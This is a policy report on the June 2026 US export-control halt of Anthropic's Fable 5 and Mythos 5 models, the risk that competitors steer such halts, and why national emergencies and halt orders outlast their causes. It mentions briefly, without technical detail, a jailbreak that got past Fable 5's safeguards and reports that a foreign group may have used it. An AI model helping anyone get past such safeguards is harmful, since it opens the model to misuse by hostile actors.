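Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

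Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad, and the Pentagon's supply chain label was only one reason. According to the White House, Anthropic had given a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to an earlier version of Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing a threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before Amazon had said anything about Fable 5.

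Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m.

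A US official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). When Amodei phoned Lutnick that night and said the letter would mean taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to those models, though its older models stayed available.

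Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

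### The letter

Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. The first regulates military-intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

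The letter applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026) and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls were gone a week later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they do not have to approve a letter like this. Acting without their approval is faster in an emergency, but it also means that a company trying to get a rival restricted has fewer people to convince.

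### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave several reasons over the following weeks. On the day of the order, they worried that someone could "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning get around its safeguards. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

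Other officials complained about the company's attitude. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Another source described Anthropic's initial position as "no, we're not going to do anything". David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration acted reluctantly, after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

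These reasons are compatible. A foreign intelligence service is the kind of user that would look for a way around the safeguards, and officials who think a company is ignoring a warning have some reason to step in. Officials also said they singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level of capability, and that any model that did would have to go through the government too.

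Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5. All of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

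Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had good reason to want that result. According to a US official, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, told the company that its early changes were not good enough. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers now agree that both its old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing.

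The government's position is weakest on consistency. The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* includes a summary of another report in which an official said the order was specific to Anthropic's response and unlikely to be extended to other companies. Regulators often go easier on companies that cooperate. But if the order depended on how Anthropic responded, a more deferential company might have been able to keep an equally risky model running.

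### What Anthropic agreed to

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release;
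- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing;
- to set up teams for joint research and supply a "significant" amount of computing power;
- to work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

It is hard to tell how much of this the government extracted. Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly lifted the controls, mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic also had little room to bargain, because it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed the listing.

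### What Amazon and other companies told officials

Herrera and Nolan give the fullest account of Jassy's conversations, relying partly on two sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Jassy brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials, which had been scheduled for some time and was about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did so later that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other developers.

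Amazon sounds more forceful in Axios' version, which says the company called officials on Thursday night to share a report showing that its researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. The government may even have asked for the report, since a source told Politico that officials had sought Amazon's feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

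At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or say what each had reported. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) also reports that a source told Reuters Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The public has no way to know whether the callers were customers worried about their own security or direct competitors of Anthropic.

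Axios wrote that these calls led to the shutdown. Kessler told the House committee that "it wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, though he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. Both accounts may be true, because a phone call can prompt an assessment that then justifies an order. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* says that the White House had the National Security Agency check Amazon's findings before it acted. If Amazon's warning prompted this check, the agency had at most about a day before the government demanded that Anthropic take the models down.

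### Was Amazon acting as a competitor?

Amazon had a lot to lose by hurting Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion in the company, and Fortune (2026) put the value of its stake at roughly $135 billion or more. Anthropic had also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon earns money by selling Claude to its cloud customers.

The case for suspicion starts with Amazon's other interests. It sells its own models, and in May it signed an AI agreement with the Pentagon while Anthropic was shut out (IBTimes UK, *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was due to start using two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's chips in 2027 (Ehsan, *$960 Billion*, 2026). Jassy almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration were getting along. He could have left the matter with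 Anthropic, which his staff had already told about the jailbreak.

The innocent explanation fits the known facts better. Amazon told Anthropic first, Jassy raised the issue on a call about something else, and he said his concern applied to the whole industry. A cloud company that hosts banks and hospitals also has good reason to worry about a model that helps hackers. And although Anthropic was a competitor, its success was worth far more to Amazon than its failure.

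OpenAI had more obvious reasons than Amazon to want Anthropic's models offline, but the published accounts don't connect it with the calls. It also wasn't entirely free to pursue Anthropic's customers, because the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. Less is known about the five unnamed companies than about Amazon. Whatever Jassy intended, the models were offline a little over a day after he spoke to Bessent, and a company with worse motives could have made the same call.

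### How capture would work

Officials depend on the industry for technical evidence, and the companies that supply it decide what to test. Suppose two developers have equally flawed models, and testers find one serious flaw in every 1,000 hours. Competitors spend 9,000 hours testing the first model and 1,000 testing the second. Officials then receive nine reports about the first developer and one about the second. Each report is accurate, but together they would lead an honest official to think that the first model was much more dangerous.

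The official also has a career incentive to act. If she ignores a warning and a hospital network goes down, there will be hearings, and her email dismissing the warning will be read aloud. If she halts a model that was safe enough, the developer will be furious, but she can say that she took no chances. A competitor therefore doesn't need to prove much, as long as its warning is one she would look bad for ignoring.

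The competitor's reward arrives without any further effort, because the halted model's customers still need something to use. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year from one model, spread evenly over the year, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act stops it for the full 45 days:

- The firm loses about $1.23 billion in revenue ($10 billion × 45/365).
- If customers move 60 percent of that spending to other developers, and one competitor gets half of what moves, the competitor gains about $370 million.
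- If a tenth of the firm's business never comes back, it loses another $1 billion a year, which would exceed the loss from the halt itself within 15 months.

Suppose that testing the model costs the competitor $5 million and has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a halt. Counting only the 45 days, the expected gain is $18.5 million in revenue. Even if half of that goes to serving the new customers, the expected gain exceeds the cost of testing. These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion from all its products in those three months.

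Some risks would deter competitors from seeking a halt. The halted firm could start testing their models in return. A halt might also frighten customers away from American AI in general, or set a precedent that hurt everyone. Fortune (2026) suggested after the June order that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would lose it billions. But a developer that is falling behind has less to fear from a precedent aimed at the most capable models, and a company that only hosts or resells other firms' models may have even less to fear.

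### Evidence from tariff exemptions

Tariff exemptions offer many decisions for studying how often private interests steer a discretionary power, which a single AI case can't show. When the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, companies could apply to the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products, and officials had a lot of discretion over the decisions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas compared the decisions on about 7,000 applications from publicly traded companies with the companies' earlier donations to politicians of each party.

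Officials approved about 15 percent of these applications. Companies that donated one standard deviation more to Republicans (a standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers is spread) had a chance of approval about 4 percentage points higher. For companies that donated one standard deviation more to Democrats, the chance was more than 3 points lower. A generous Republican donor therefore had a nearly one in five chance of approval, compared with closer to one in nine for a generous Democratic donor.

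Republican donors did well and Democratic donors did badly, which is fairly strong evidence of favoritism. Companies that donate a lot might also hire better lawyers and write better applications, but that would have helped donors to both parties. The study can't show, however, that any official consciously traded an exemption for a donation.

The study is about companies winning favors for themselves, which is different from getting a rival punished. The Commerce Department's exemptions from steel and aluminum tariffs are a closer comparison, because American producers could object to another company's request. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the department approved about two-thirds of requests but most often denied those that had drawn an objection. There is an innocent explanation here as well. The department was supposed to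 consider whether American producers could supply the metal, so it made sense to ask them, although they stood to make the sale if the request failed.

A halt order would get far more attention than one of 7,000 applications, and publicity should make favoritism riskier. But a halt also involves many smaller decisions that few people notice, such as which customers can keep using the model, whether a proposed fix is good enough and whether to renew the order. Lutnick's list of organizations approved to use Mythos 5 was one of these decisions, and it resembles a tariff exemption much more than the original letter does. If donations buy influence over a halt, they will probably do so in these smaller decisions.

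### Disclosing who supplied the evidence

Congress could require the Secretary to tell the halted developer, and later the public, which companies had supplied evidence or asked for action. In June, four House members sought some of this information in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick which contractors and outside evaluators had taken part in the decision, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. The four included Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced the two halt bills a month later.

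For many kinds of pending decision, the Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who lobbies its staff privately to file a summary of the conversation, usually within two business days. A similar rule for halt orders could require companies to report their calls with officials and to list their competing products, their investments in the developer and any large deals that the order might affect. The rule would not delay a halt, because companies could file after the order took effect.

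Some companies would keep quiet about real dangers if they had to put their names to a warning. Employees of the halted developer might have even more to fear, and Congress should let them stay anonymous. There is much less reason to hide a large company's name, especially when it has a competing product. The present system doesn't reliably protect anyone, since Amazon's name came out within days while the five other callers escaped attention.

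Disclosure also leaves officials to judge whether a warning is right. In the Amazon case, officials knew that the company had invested in Anthropic, and that probably made its warning more persuasive. A form listing Amazon's interests would have shown large ones on both sides.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Federal criminal law bars executive branch employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. The law does not cover the president or a company that sends in evidence. A company commits a separate crime if it knowingly lies to a department about an important fact, but not if it sends a truthful report about a rival and none about itself.

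Congress shouldn't ban competitors from reporting dangers, because they are often the first to find them, but it could keep them out of the decision. A company with a competing product could submit evidence, but its employees could not evaluate the evidence, advise the Secretary on whether to act, or help judge whether the developer had fixed the problem. The same rule should apply to experts on loan from a competitor and, for a year or two, to officials who recently worked for one.

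Standards are harder to protect from competitors' influence. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that the White House also invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to review its oversight framework. These companies know the subject, and as competitors, each has a reason to object if another tries to skew the rules. But they might all be happy with a standard that a smaller developer couldn't afford to meet.

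### Independent evaluators

The best protection against a selective report is for someone else to repeat the test on competitors' models. Anthropic's proposed scale also relies on comparison, since its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what other tools can already do. A report of a weakness that every model shares would score low on this criterion, however alarming it sounded.

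Testing other models wouldn't settle everything, because the same jailbreak could be more dangerous in a more capable model. This was roughly the government's argument about Mythos. Evaluators would therefore need to find out what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Anthropic says Amazon's technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A government laboratory could have checked this claim and published the result, with the dangerous details removed, while the models were still offline.

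Congress could let the Secretary act immediately on a competitor's report but make the order lapse after, say, seven days unless evaluators had reproduced the result and tested comparable models. A proper test for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could take weeks, so an extension would be reasonable if the evaluators themselves asked for it and explained why.

Evaluators who are independent of everyone are hard to find. CAISI does not compete with Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. The private evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would work for the developers that hire them, so their bias would probably favor those developers, unlike a competitor's. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and it answers to neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic's rivals. An American Secretary might not want to depend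 on a foreign agency, but a second opinion from one would be hard to dismiss as the work of a competitor.

Narrower orders would help too, because they reduce what a competitor can gain. Suppose the order in the earlier example had stopped only the model's cybersecurity functions, and these brought in 5 percent of its revenue. The firm would lose about $62 million over 45 days instead of $1.23 billion, and the competitor would gain about $18.5 million. At one-in-twenty odds, the competitor's $5 million of testing would bring in less than $1 million on average.

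## Why US national emergencies last for decades

A halt order could remain in force after the danger that justified it has passed. Nobody has yet issued one under a halt statute, but US presidents have declared national emergencies for more than a century. Congress passed a law in 1976 to stop those emergencies from becoming permanent, yet most of the emergencies now in force are more than ten years old.

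### Four emergencies that nobody had ended

In the early 1970s Charles Mathias, a Republican senator, discovered that President Truman's 1950 emergency over the Korean War was still in force, and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A special Senate committee formed in 1973 found three more. President Roosevelt had declared the oldest in March 1933, when he closed the banks for a few days to stop panicked withdrawals. President Nixon had declared the other two, during a postal strike that lasted about a week in 1970 and a currency crisis in 1971.

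Goitein (2024) told a Senate committee, in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*, that together these declarations gave the president hundreds of powers, including powers to seize property, control transport and restrict travel. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on emergency powers. Presidents did not have to renew the four declarations, so each would last until somebody ended it, and nobody had much reason to.

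Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It cut off the powers that the four old emergencies had unlocked and set rules for new ones:

- The president must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and (as Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains) specify which laws he or other officials will use.
- The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.
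- Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on ending it.
- Congress could end an emergency at any time by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. An early draft required the president to find that a declaration was "essential" to the country's defense, safety or well-being, but a Senate committee considered even that too broad. The committee left the definition to the separate laws that grant emergency powers, most of which don't contain one. Under many of these laws, a president can therefore declare or renew an emergency without having to establish any particular facts.

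### How Congress lost its veto

The vote of both houses was the strongest of these checks, but it lasted only seven years, until the Supreme Court undid it in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the country. The House of Representatives overruled them on its own, under a law that gave either house a veto. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president.

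Under the 1976 Act, Congress could end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but this also bypassed the president. Congress therefore changed the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who wants to keep an emergency will presumably do so, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Diamond calls this hurdle "effectively insurmountable".

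Congress tested its power to end a national emergency in 2019. It had refused to give President Trump all of the billions of dollars he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so on 15 February he declared an emergency to take money from military construction projects. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) quotes his explanation: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster."

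The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Under the original 1976 rules, the emergency would have ended that day. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed another resolution in September, which Trump also vetoed, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him. President Biden revoked the emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back, four years later.

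Before 2019, members of Congress had introduced only one resolution to end a national emergency, although by Goitein's count Congress should have met more than 90 times to review existing ones. In 2023 Congress passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, and Biden signed it into law, but he had already promised to end the emergency himself the following month.

House leaders have also found a way around the Act's deadlines. The Act fast-tracks resolutions to end an emergency by setting time limits in calendar days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's first tariff emergencies. The rule spared members who might have voted against the tariffs from having to choose between their constituents and the president.

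### How many emergencies there are

Published totals of US national emergencies differ, partly because presidents keep declaring new ones and partly because people disagree about what counts. The fullest list is the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. On 24 June 2026 it contained 91 declarations, starting with one from 1979. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of these within the previous year, so at least 47 were in force, and possibly a few others whose status is unclear.

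Of those 47 emergencies, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. Trump has since declared at least one more, about foreign-made equipment for the power grid, according to *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* (Little 2025, History, updated August 2026).

Counts of US national emergencies differ. Goitein counted 79 declarations in May 2024, with 43 in force, while The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives another total in its title. The Brennan Center revised its list to add a declaration about Hurricane Katrina, which it had omitted because President George W. Bush had not cited the 1976 Act.

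The dates in the Brennan Center's table also show that emergencies have been lasting longer. Presidents declared 29 emergencies by the end of 2000, and 12 of them lasted at least ten years. They declared 27 from 2001 to 2015, and 22 of those lasted that long. Some of the early ones were stopgaps that presidents soon replaced with new declarations on the same subject, which makes the difference look larger than it is. Still, an emergency declared today will probably outlast the term of the president who declares it.

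### The Iran emergency of 1979

President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. He also froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, under agreements that also set up a tribunal to settle the two countries' financial claims. President Reagan still renewed the emergency every year he was in office, and according to Little, every president since has done the same.

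Trump's latest renewal of the Iran emergency, dated 3 November, takes it into its 48th year (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran*, 2026). He gave his reason in one sentence, saying that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the process of carrying out the 1981 agreements is "ongoing". Biden had used the same words two years earlier (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2024). A conflict in Iran disrupted global energy markets between the two notices, but Trump did not mention it in his.

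Both reasons are probably true, but neither describes an emergency, because two hostile governments can go without normal relations for a century. Goitein told Little that the United States is still in this emergency "because that's when we started the sanctions and we still want to do them".

A second Iran emergency, declared in March 1995, is renewed separately each year. The Brennan Center notes that it technically lapsed for two months in 2018. President Obama had renewed it early, in January 2017, shortly before he left office. President Trump did not renew it until March 2018, when he continued the emergency as if it had never stopped.

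### Why presidents keep renewing them

Most long emergencies exist to support sanctions. To impose them under IEEPA, the president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. By Goitein's count, 72 of the 79 emergencies declared by May 2024 were wholly or mainly about sanctions. Of the 24 emergencies on the June 2026 list that had lasted more than ten years, 22 were based on IEEPA.

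Presidents often intend these sanctions to last, and Congress has mostly accepted the arrangement. The emergency declaration has become a formality. When Obama imposed sanctions on Venezuelan officials in 2015, he declared the situation in Venezuela an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security. After Venezuela's president reacted angrily, an Obama adviser said that the United States did not believe Venezuela posed a threat to its security and that the administration simply had "a framework for how we formalize these executive orders". Trump renewed the emergency in February 2026.

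To renew a sanctions emergency, the president only has to issue about a page of text a year. Ending one could release a hostile government's money and would let his opponents call him weak. Sanctions hurt foreigners most, and they can't vote in American elections. The American companies that lose sales are scattered across many industries. It is also hard to tell when sanctions have worked. In an earlier report, the Brennan Center complained of "no clear metrics to assess their success or failure".

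Emergencies also last because other laws and orders come to depend on them. In 2003 President Bush declared one to protect a fund for rebuilding Iraq. Obama ended the fund's special protection in 2014 but kept the emergency because later sanctions relied on it. Trump renewed it in May 2026. Presidents have also renewed an emergency declared in 2001 because the main export-control law had lapsed, even though Congress replaced most of that law in 2018.

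Emergencies that don't involve sanctions tend to be shorter. Goitein found that presidents had usually revoked them or let them expire once the threat passed. The 2009 swine flu emergency appears to have lapsed without anyone renewing it, so the one-year limit does end emergencies when the president has no further use for the power.

The two old exceptions are a 1996 emergency that lets the government control ships' movements near Cuba and Bush's declaration after the attacks of September 11, which Trump renewed this September for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Bush used the September 11 emergency to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, and in 2017 Trump used it to address a shortage of Air Force pilots. The shortage was long-standing and had nothing to do with the attacks, but using the existing emergency was easier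 than asking Congress for a new law.

### Would a halt last as long?

A halted AI developer would be a much more determined opponent than the typical target of sanctions. It would have American employees, investors and customers, and it would lose money every day of the halt. Organized domestic opposition can end an emergency quickly, as it did after Hurricane Katrina. In September 2005 President Bush used the Katrina emergency to suspend a law that guarantees local wage rates to workers on federal construction projects. Unions objected, and some Republicans in Congress joined them. A Democratic congressman introduced a resolution to end the emergency, the only resolution to end any national emergency introduced before 2019. Bush revoked the emergency after eight weeks, before Congress could vote.

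A halt order also differs from a declaration of emergency, which by itself restrains nobody and can stay in force after the measures that cost companies money have ended. In August 2020 Trump used a 2019 emergency about foreign technology to order bans on TikTok and WeChat. TikTok and a group of WeChat users sued, judges blocked the bans before they took full effect, and Biden revoked them the next year. The 2019 emergency is still in force. Similarly, Trump ended his emergency tariffs in February 2026 after losing in the Supreme Court, but a month later he renewed the emergency he had used to impose the broadest of them.

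The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which also fits this pattern. On this evidence, a 47-year halt of a large American developer is very unlikely.

A halt of a year or two is easier to imagine. Anthropic has fought the Pentagon's supply chain label since March with excellent lawyers, and nine months later part of the label is still in force. A developer with less money might run out of cash or lose its best engineers before it won. Its rivals would be gaining customers from the halt and might tell officials that the danger remained. The National Energy Emergency has similar beneficiaries in the coal industry. It also has plenty of domestic opponents, but Diamond reports that Trump extended it in January 2026 without further explanation.

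The developer might also stop contesting the halt if, six months in, it released a better model that the order did not cover, since it would then have little reason to spend money freeing the old one. The order could stay in force for years without doing much harm. The conditions officials attach to lifting a halt are more likely to do lasting damage. A developer desperate to get its model back might agree to give the government early access to every future model, and once the halt was lifted, neither side would have a pressing reason to revisit the deal.

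The two House bills treat expiry very differently. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date, so a shutdown would last until somebody ended it, as Roosevelt's 1933 emergency did. The FRONTIER Act requires renewal every 90 days and sets criteria for lifting an order, safeguards that the sanctions emergencies lack. But "imminent catastrophic risk" could become a stock phrase, as "unusual and extraordinary threat" did, and a busy department could copy most of each finding from the last one, as presidents have done with Iran.

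If Congress disagreed with a halt order, it would be in the same position as in 2019. Under *Chadha*, it could end the order against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, unless the statute required Congress's approval for the order to continue.

### Emergencies and democracy in other countries

Some emergencies abroad have done far more damage than the American ones. Egypt was under emergency rule almost continuously from the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 until 2012. The police used it to detain people without charge, and a parliament controlled by the ruling party kept extending it. In Venezuela, President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency in 2016 and renewed it repeatedly. The Fulcrum's opinion article *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise* recounts how the emergency let him rule by decree and sideline the legislature.

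Notorious cases like these can't show what usually happens. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline while it was under a state of emergency. For example, if 4 in every 100 democracies declined in a year without an emergency, about 7 in 100 would decline in a year with one.

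Emergency declarations may not cause the democratic decline that follows them. Governments declare emergencies during coups, insurgencies and economic collapses, which can themselves weaken a democracy. Some leaders already want to escape their parliament's control and declare an emergency for that purpose. Maduro issued his decree weeks after the opposition had won control of the legislature. The legislature rejected it, but a supreme court packed with his allies let it stand. Without the decree, he might well have found another way to bypass the legislature.

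A statistical study can compare countries in similar trouble, but leaders' intentions are hard to measure. The finding is good evidence that an emergency is a warning sign, but weaker evidence that a democracy would have stayed healthy without emergency powers in its constitution.

The study also mainly concerns powers much broader than a halt power. According to Goitein, at least 172 countries have constitutional provisions for emergency rule, and many of these provisions let the government suspend rights. A Secretary who could stop an AI model would not gain the authority to detain critics or postpone an election. The closest danger to the one Lührmann and Rooney studied would be an order that cut journalists or opposition parties off from a model they relied on, especially if the Secretary kept renewing it until after the vote.

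## Can an expiry date hold?

The yearly expiry date on US national emergencies has little effect, because the president can renew them very easily. A halt law could make renewal harder, depending on who can extend an order and what they have to do first.

### Four kinds of expiry rule

Congress could choose among four rules for ending a halt order:

- An official can renew the order at will, without having to establish any particular facts. Presidents renew national emergencies this way.
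- An official can renew the order only by making a new finding that the facts still meet the trigger. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach.
- The order lapses unless the legislature votes to continue it.
- The order ends on a fixed date, and nobody can extend it under the same law.

If officials can renew an emergency order at will, an expiry date mostly ends emergencies they have stopped caring about. Requiring a new finding for each renewal makes the official do some work and gives a judge something to review, but the person who wanted the order still decides whether to keep it. Requiring a legislative vote or setting a fixed limit on renewal takes that decision away from the official.

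In the United States, requiring a legislative vote to continue a halt is more similar to setting a fixed limit than it seems. Because of *Chadha*, Congress would have to pass a law to continue the halt, and it could do the same for a halt that had reached a fixed limit. The main difference is that a statute can provide for a quick vote on renewal, while a new bill might sit in committee for a year.

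Requiring approval would also raise the number of votes a president needs to keep an emergency going. At present, he needs just over a third of the votes in one house, because that is enough to sustain a veto. If Congress had to approve the emergency, he would need a majority in both houses, and the House's 2019 vote against the border emergency would have been enough to end it.

### Twelve findings for a three-year halt

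The FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives sets no limit on the number of renewals. If a three-year halt (1,095 days) began with a 45-day provisional order, the remaining 1,050 days would require at least 12 periods of 90 days. The Secretary of Commerce would have to make a preliminary determination, then one finding for the final order and 11 more for the renewals.

The same Secretary could make all twelve decisions without the agreement of her Under Secretary or a vote in Congress. The developer could challenge every renewal in court as a new final order, but the bill grants a hearing only on the provisional order. The Secretary could therefore renew the halt eleven times without another hearing.

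Without the ban on repeat provisional orders, the Secretary could cover three years with 25 of them and never make a full finding. Most challenges to a provisional order have to wait for a final one, so the developer might spend those three years unable to go to court. With the ban, she has at most 45 days to make that finding. She may have less, because a provisional order lapses seven days after she decides the developer's hearing. If the developer applied for a hearing at once and she ruled against it on day 20, she would have until day 27 to issue a final order.

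The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, and she must renew a final order before it lapses. If she missed either deadline, even by a day, she would have to start again with a new provisional order, which the ban forbids unless the facts are materially different. A halted developer would have a good argument under the bill against a Secretary who renewed late and carried on regardless, as President Trump did with the second Iran emergency.

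But the ban weakens with time, because it depends on how the new facts differ from those behind the earlier provisional order. After two years, the developer will probably have changed its model, safeguards and customers, so a Secretary who missed a renewal that late could easily find a material difference.

A halt may also cover more models over time. Unless the order provides otherwise, a halt covers modified versions of the halted model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so by the third year an order against a single model could cover much of what its developer makes.

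### The coal plant that could not close

The Energy Department's recent orders to coal plants closely match the FRONTIER Act's rule. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy temporarily order "almost any change" to the electricity system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The power dates from 1935. A 2015 amendment let these orders override environmental rules, subject to 90-day renewal limits, according to the trade magazine POWER. Earlier administrations had used the power for a few days at a time during extreme weather, according to Plumer's *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running* (2026).

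Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. State regulators and MISO, which runs the grid in 15 states, had approved the plan after finding that the replacement sources would be reliable. Eight days before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. He has since renewed the order six times:

| Signed | Ran or runs until | Main reasons given |
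|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | 21 August 2025 | A shortage of electricity and power plants, with the greatest risk in August |
| 20 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 | A shortage of electricity and power plants |
| 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | Tight reserves all year round |
| February 2026 | 18 May 2026 | The plant's output during a winter storm |
| 18 May 2026 | 16 August 2026 | Tight reserves, as in earlier orders |
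| 14 August 2026 | 14 November 2026 | The plant's output since January, demand from AI data centers, and shortages likely to last for years |
| 13 November 2026 | 12 February 2027 | Preventing blackouts |

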